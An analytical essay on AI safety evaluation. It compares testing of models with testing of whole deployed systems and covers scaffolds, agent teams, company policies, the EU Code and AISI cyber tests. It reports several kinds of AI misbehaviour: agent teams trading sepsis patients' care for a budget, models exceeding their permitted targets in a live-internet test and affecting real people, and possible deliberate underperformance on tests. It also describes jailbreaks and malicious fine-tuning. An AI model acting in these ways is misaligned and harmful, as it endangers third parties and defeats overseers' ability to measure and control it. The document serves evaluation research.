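Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, collecting 60,112 scored answers. The models answered each question either directly or through one of three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. On average, these two each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third,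 map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

The average for map-reduce combines larger changes in opposite directions. On the flattery test, which measures whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The scaffold's average effect on this test was close to zero, so a company that knew only the average would have badly misjudged either model.

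Some of the 7.3-point drop comes from the benchmarks' question format. Three of the four use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the parts it sent out. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of questions, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Asking open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones changed safety benchmark scores by about 5 to 20 points. So the drop doesn't show that map-reduce makes models less safe by the same amount in real use.

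Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. This comparison understates how much scaffolds can matter. Increases and decreases in scores cancel out in the scaffold figure, and the benchmark figure is large partly because some tests are much harder than others.

Teams of agents have produced larger changes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on ten consulting jobs and two programming jobs. In each job, the most profitable solution conflicted with how the developer had trained the model to behave. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting jobs, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored an average of 2.92 points lower on ethics than the single agent,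 on a seven-point scale.

Part of the difference came from refusals. A single agent sometimes refused a consulting job, but in a team, the other agents stopped emailing those that refused and carried on without them. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal from the comparison, 78% of the gap remained. Agents working on a narrow part of a job tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole job.

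Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at the programming jobs. In one, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

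A single agent mostly protected the patients, but a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, was much more likely to protect the budget. These are the changes in the share of sepsis cases caught when a team replaced the single agent, along with the results for a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommended articles free of misinformation (percentage points) |
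|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model had the largest drop on one job and the smallest on the other. An evaluator couldn't have predicted either result from tests of the single agent or from the result on the other job.

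The main cause on the sepsis job seems to have been that no agent acted as if it were responsible for the finished program. Team members were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well on the news job, and it held consistently for only one of the five models.

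Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The teams did best when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, and the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. Together, these two changes brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis job for all five models. On the news job they did nearly as well, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points lower.

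Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their study also shares several researchers and both programming jobs with the one by Shen and colleagues, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The jobs forced a choice between two goals, which probably makes the effect of a team larger than it would be on ordinary work. But the weights were the same in each comparison, so the differences must come from how people arranged the agents.

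Clymer and colleagues had already allowed for this kind of problem in 2024. Their procedure first assesses what each part of a deployment could do by itself, then what harm the parts could cause by interacting. The sepsis teams show why the second stage is necessary even when the parts are identical and all trying to cooperate.

### Is it enough to test the deployed system?

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that only the deployed configuration can be judged. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the case in a formula:

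B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is everything built around the weights, such as prompts, memory and tools. C is the context, including who uses the system and who oversees it. M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

Two medical systems that use the same model can differ in how cautiously they behave. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, one system might pass on the model's first answer, while a more cautious one makes the model ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. No test of the weights could reveal this difference.

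An evaluator can't add a standard correction for the scaffold either, because the same scaffold can affect models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four scaffolds and had trained raters score 180 conversations on how well the answers helped users check them. A scaffold with instructions to give this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. Each combination of model and scaffold had only about 15 conversations, but the difference for Claude is too large to be chance.

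*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. In its data, the choice of model mattered far less than how the business configured it. Vendors test models on precisely specified tasks, so the results reveal little about how a model will behave for someone who describes a job in one sentence.

The best reply is that a bound requires knowing only the worst value B could take, not its actual value. If a model fails a dangerous task with every scaffold, tool and context an attacker could use, it will also fail with the ones in any particular deployment, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which those are. Evaluators can estimate the worst value through strong elicitation with a sufficient margin. This also covers thousands of deployments at once, whereas a developer could never test each customer's configuration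 separately and won't have attackers' configurations to test.

Tests of whole systems also can't cover systems that nobody has built yet. If an evaluator had tested every product based on Model A in the month before the new tool came out, all of them might have passed. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that testing whole systems is harder to scale and to compare between companies. They propose testing with a fixed set of scaffolds and stating which configurations each result covers. That would make the results easier to compare and their limits clearer, but a fixed set would still leave out scaffolds built later.

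Supporters of whole-system testing could answer that tests of the model have the same gap, only hidden in the margin. This criticism is fair when the margin is a round number that nobody has justified. It is less fair when the model still fails after the evaluator has given it perfect help with each difficult step, because that result also applies to future tools. The result still depends on the evaluator having identified the right steps.

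The two sides are partly talking about different risks. Someone who misuses a model will look for the configuration that works best, so the evaluator needs to measure the worst case, which testing one product won't do. A hospital that worries about missed sepsis cases wants to know how its single configuration behaves. Testing the model at its most capable won't show whether a team of agents will fail to check its work. A developer that sells a model to hospitals and also has to prevent misuse needs both kinds of test.

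The case for relying on the model's inability also weakens as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that these arguments will suit early systems but not last, because models will eventually cross the thresholds. The three-step task suggests that the arguments will stop working somewhat before models reach them. As a model gets better at more of the steps, the number of separate advances needed to make it dangerous falls from three to one, while its score on the whole task may stay close to zero. When only one step is left, an evaluator can still report that the model fails, but the report should name the missing step, and the developer should be ready to withdraw the model when someone supplies it.

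## Do current safety rules test the model or the system?

Most current safety rules require a risk assessment of a model but call for testers to equip it roughly as an attacker or a customer would, so the test covers something between the model alone and a complete system. The European Union's rules and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how fully testers should equip the model, and in whether a new tool built by someone else is a reason to test again.

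### What the tester has to attach

The European rules are the most detailed. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet those duties. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The duties themselves are law, and according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), from August 2, 2026 the Commission can demand access to a model or order a recall.

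The Code's safety chapter covers models, not the systems people build on them. But under its opening principles, an assessment may have to consider the software a model will be part of and the computing power it will run with. The rules on elicitation are more concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they require tests to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match both what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation.

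"Expected use" includes any system the developer is planning or considering. It also includes systems that people already build around similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way. So if biologists routinely connect rival models to protein-design software, a developer can't leave out that combination just because its own product doesn't offer it. The rule doesn't cover a tool that nobody has yet connected to any model.

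It is harder to check whether tests match what a misuser would do. The company practices listed by the Future of Life Institute include scoring some weapons tests on five attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but is almost certain to do so in a thousand. Five attempts may be a fair number for laboratory work, but would be far too few for hacking.

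Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, does not prescribe an elicitation method. It requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports containing its capability tests and reasoning, but lets the company decide how to run the tests. Earlier versions were stricter. The first, from 2023, specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, which is no longer in the main text.

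Anthropic explained in 2024 that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that nobody could yet say precisely how large the buffer should be. Both points are fair, but the change also makes it much harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken a rule. The policy also says that separate documents will cover any legal requirements that go further, so Anthropic's signature on the Code still has some effect.

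The policy is more specific about whom to worry about. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is based on a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date is a good idea because a company that compared each model with its latest competitors could find almost no uplift every time, even as the total kept growing.

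Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers try to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model. They use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers similarly add scaffolds and other augmentations, so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build.

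| | EU Code (2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning | State-of-the-art elicitation, with all three as examples | No method prescribed | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Suitable scaffolds and other augmentations |
| Whose resources to match | Likely misusers and expected users | No matching rule, though the thresholds describe particular attackers | The attacker in the company's threat model | People likely to build systems with the model |
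| Margin | Must allow for later improvement and weak elicitation; no number | None stated | Treats each result as a lower bound; no number | An alert level that gives warning before the next test; no fixed size |
| What prompts a new assessment | A material change in tools, computation or use, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | A significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights | Regular tests, more often if progress speeds up |

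### Margins without numbers

None of the four gives a numerical margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence, so it had used rough estimates instead.

The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, including written reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But written reasoning nearly doubled GPT-4's score on medical calculations, so leaving it out is a significant omission. The explicit rule evidently didn't guarantee that testers would follow it, although it did let the company notice and report the failure.

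One set of tests also finished three days late because the staff wanted more time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between assessments from three months to six. That probably produced better tests, but it also doubled the time in which someone could publish a better scaffold before the next assessment.

### What counts as a reason to test again

A developer that follows the Code must update its report on a model if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. New tools, more computation at the time of use, and changes in how people integrate the model can all do this, even if the weights stay the same. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a new test when the system changes.

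Anthropic's triggers for extra analysis between its regular reports mostly concern models. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Another company's release of a tool doesn't trigger one. The regular reports cover every publicly released model, so the next one should take the tool into account. But each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier, and the next may come six months later. For Model A in the three-step example, which lacked only the step the tool supplied, the public might wait seven months for an analysis, though Anthropic could act sooner.

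The consequences of a bad result have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its commitment to delay now depends on what its competitors are doing, though it remains free to pause for other reasons.

There is a good case for assessing on a schedule rather than only at release. After a pilot project on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies, METR (2026) concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of one model at its public launch. A company may use a model internally for months before launch, with more permissions than its customers get and with different tools. A schedule can still miss sudden changes, so METR's (2025) sample policy,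 based on the Code, also sets trigger points for lighter and fuller tests throughout development and deployment.

### A hardened network with the safeguards off

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported what two OpenAI models could do to a simulated company network. The network, called Zero Energy, had much stronger security than earlier test networks and, unlike them, had no weak path deliberately left for the models to find. Constantin (2026) gives these results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

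| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

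The missing defenders and the extra access both made the task easier than a real attack on a similar company. We can't tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without the extra access, or how long they could have continued once a security team noticed them. The results do show that the models could find and follow a route through a well-protected network without human help, which is more than AISI had seen before. They also support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest risk category for cyber capability.

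Testing a model with its safeguards off makes sense for estimating what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. It is the wrong way to predict what happens when an ordinary customer makes a harmful request, because the deployed system also includes refusals, monitoring and account limits. AISI states that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

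The protection that safeguards give depends on how persistent the attacker is. In one set of OpenAI's tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which could stop the attacker well before the tenth. Getting one answer is also much easier than getting a model to cooperate for the 15 hours that a typical run took. A test of the deployed system would have to measure the combined effect of repeated attempts, account limits and long runs.

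GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the other models' successes, because the failures apply only to the scaffold, tools and budget that AISI used. Someone might still get further with Sol by adding a better tool or a stronger partner model.

Rapid change also makes any result hard to rely on for long. AISI reported the first success on its earlier, weakly defended network in April 2026, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13. A company that assessed the cyber risk in April and waited the full six months to reassess it would have done so only once before the harder network was breached too.

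### When a realistic test escapes

The most realistic tests can harm people who aren't part of them. In an evaluation that began in July 2026, AISI gave models live internet access. OpenAI explains that this was meant to let the models download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits.

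Some models went beyond those limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Two of the 19 events AISI identified across the evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Live internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

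Without internet access, the tests are safer but less like the system an attacker would use. This difference could matter a lot, since the retrieval experiments show that a single document can restore a missing fact. Testers could partly make up for the loss by copying useful software and documents onto a closed network, but the model could then use only what they thought to copy. OpenAI has instead promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier evaluations.

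### How far limited ability carried Anthropic's conclusion

The third source of risk in these policies, after weapons and hacking, is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether models with bad aims could do serious damage, particularly inside Anthropic. This assessment is closer to a test of a system than most evaluations are, because Anthropic knows what permissions its agents have and how it monitors them. The report combines a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities with evidence about their behaviour and the safeguards around them.

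Anthropic assessed the whole system and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that this was probably right, but they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

That makes the conclusion temporary, since it weakens with each more capable model. It also depends on tests detecting the change. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, and its score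 would then look the same as that of a model that lacks the capability.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. The reviewers couldn't run the models with better scaffolds, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that Anthropic's elicitation was strong enough.

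METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the report, on the automation of AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in February that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The two reviews cover different risks, but in both it has become harder to argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

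### Why open weights are the hardest case

OpenAI can make Astra refuse requests, monitor how people use it, close accounts and withdraw it. OpenAI loses these controls over a model once it publishes the weights, because anyone can run a copy on their own computers and train the refusals away. A test with safeguards off therefore measures what any competent user can get from an open-weight model on the day it is released, whereas for a model on a company's servers it measures something close to the worst case.

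OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes two versions. In the first, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. In the second, which focused on hacking, they trained it on security challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

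Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase what such models could do in biology, but didn't substantially advance the frontier. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

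This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions, because the researchers combined further training with retrieval, as a capable attacker would, and looked for the best performance they could get. But the argument depends on o3's rating. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, a model that scored below it could still have been above the threshold.

The result also reflects the training methods, tools and teacher models available in August 2025. People have had more than a year to improve on these, and could now train the same weights on answers from far stronger models. Most attackers would probably choose a newer open-weight model instead, which makes gpt-oss matter less, but the original test is still out of date as a measure of what gpt-oss can do.

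The comparison with other open-weight models was a reasonable way to estimate what one release would add at the time, but it leaves out the combined effect of many small additions. That combined effect should be assessed before each release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

### Who should have to pay for this?

Developers can fairly object that they could never test every system. Testing one model with five scaffolds, four sets of tools and three kinds of fine-tuning would involve 60 combinations, or 720 runs if each were tested 12 times. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the runs alone would cost about $121,000. They would take about 11,000 hours in total, although many could run at once. A leading developer could easily afford that for one dangerous task, but there are many such tasks, and a university group might not be able to afford even one.

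Running the models may also cost less than building the test. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra probably cost around $2,000 in model usage. A small developer would find it much harder to build such a test than to pay to use one, so public institutes could lower the cost considerably by running shared test networks.

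The usual answer is that effort should be proportionate to risk. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter, in a statement hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs thought this threshold might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but worried that it would soon stop picking out the most advanced ones.

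*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* normally requires the companies it covers to use independent outside evaluators, but it exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence for this. Repeating months of testing on a model that is almost the same as its predecessor seems wasteful, especially for a developer with a limited budget.

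Models with similar overall scores can pose very different risks. An exemption based on those scores would have treated Model A and Model B in the three-step example as equally safe. A regulator could therefore ask every developer to start with cheap tests of the separate steps. Developers whose models fail most steps even with expert help could stop there, but any developer whose model fails only one step should have to pay for the full tests, however small the company is.
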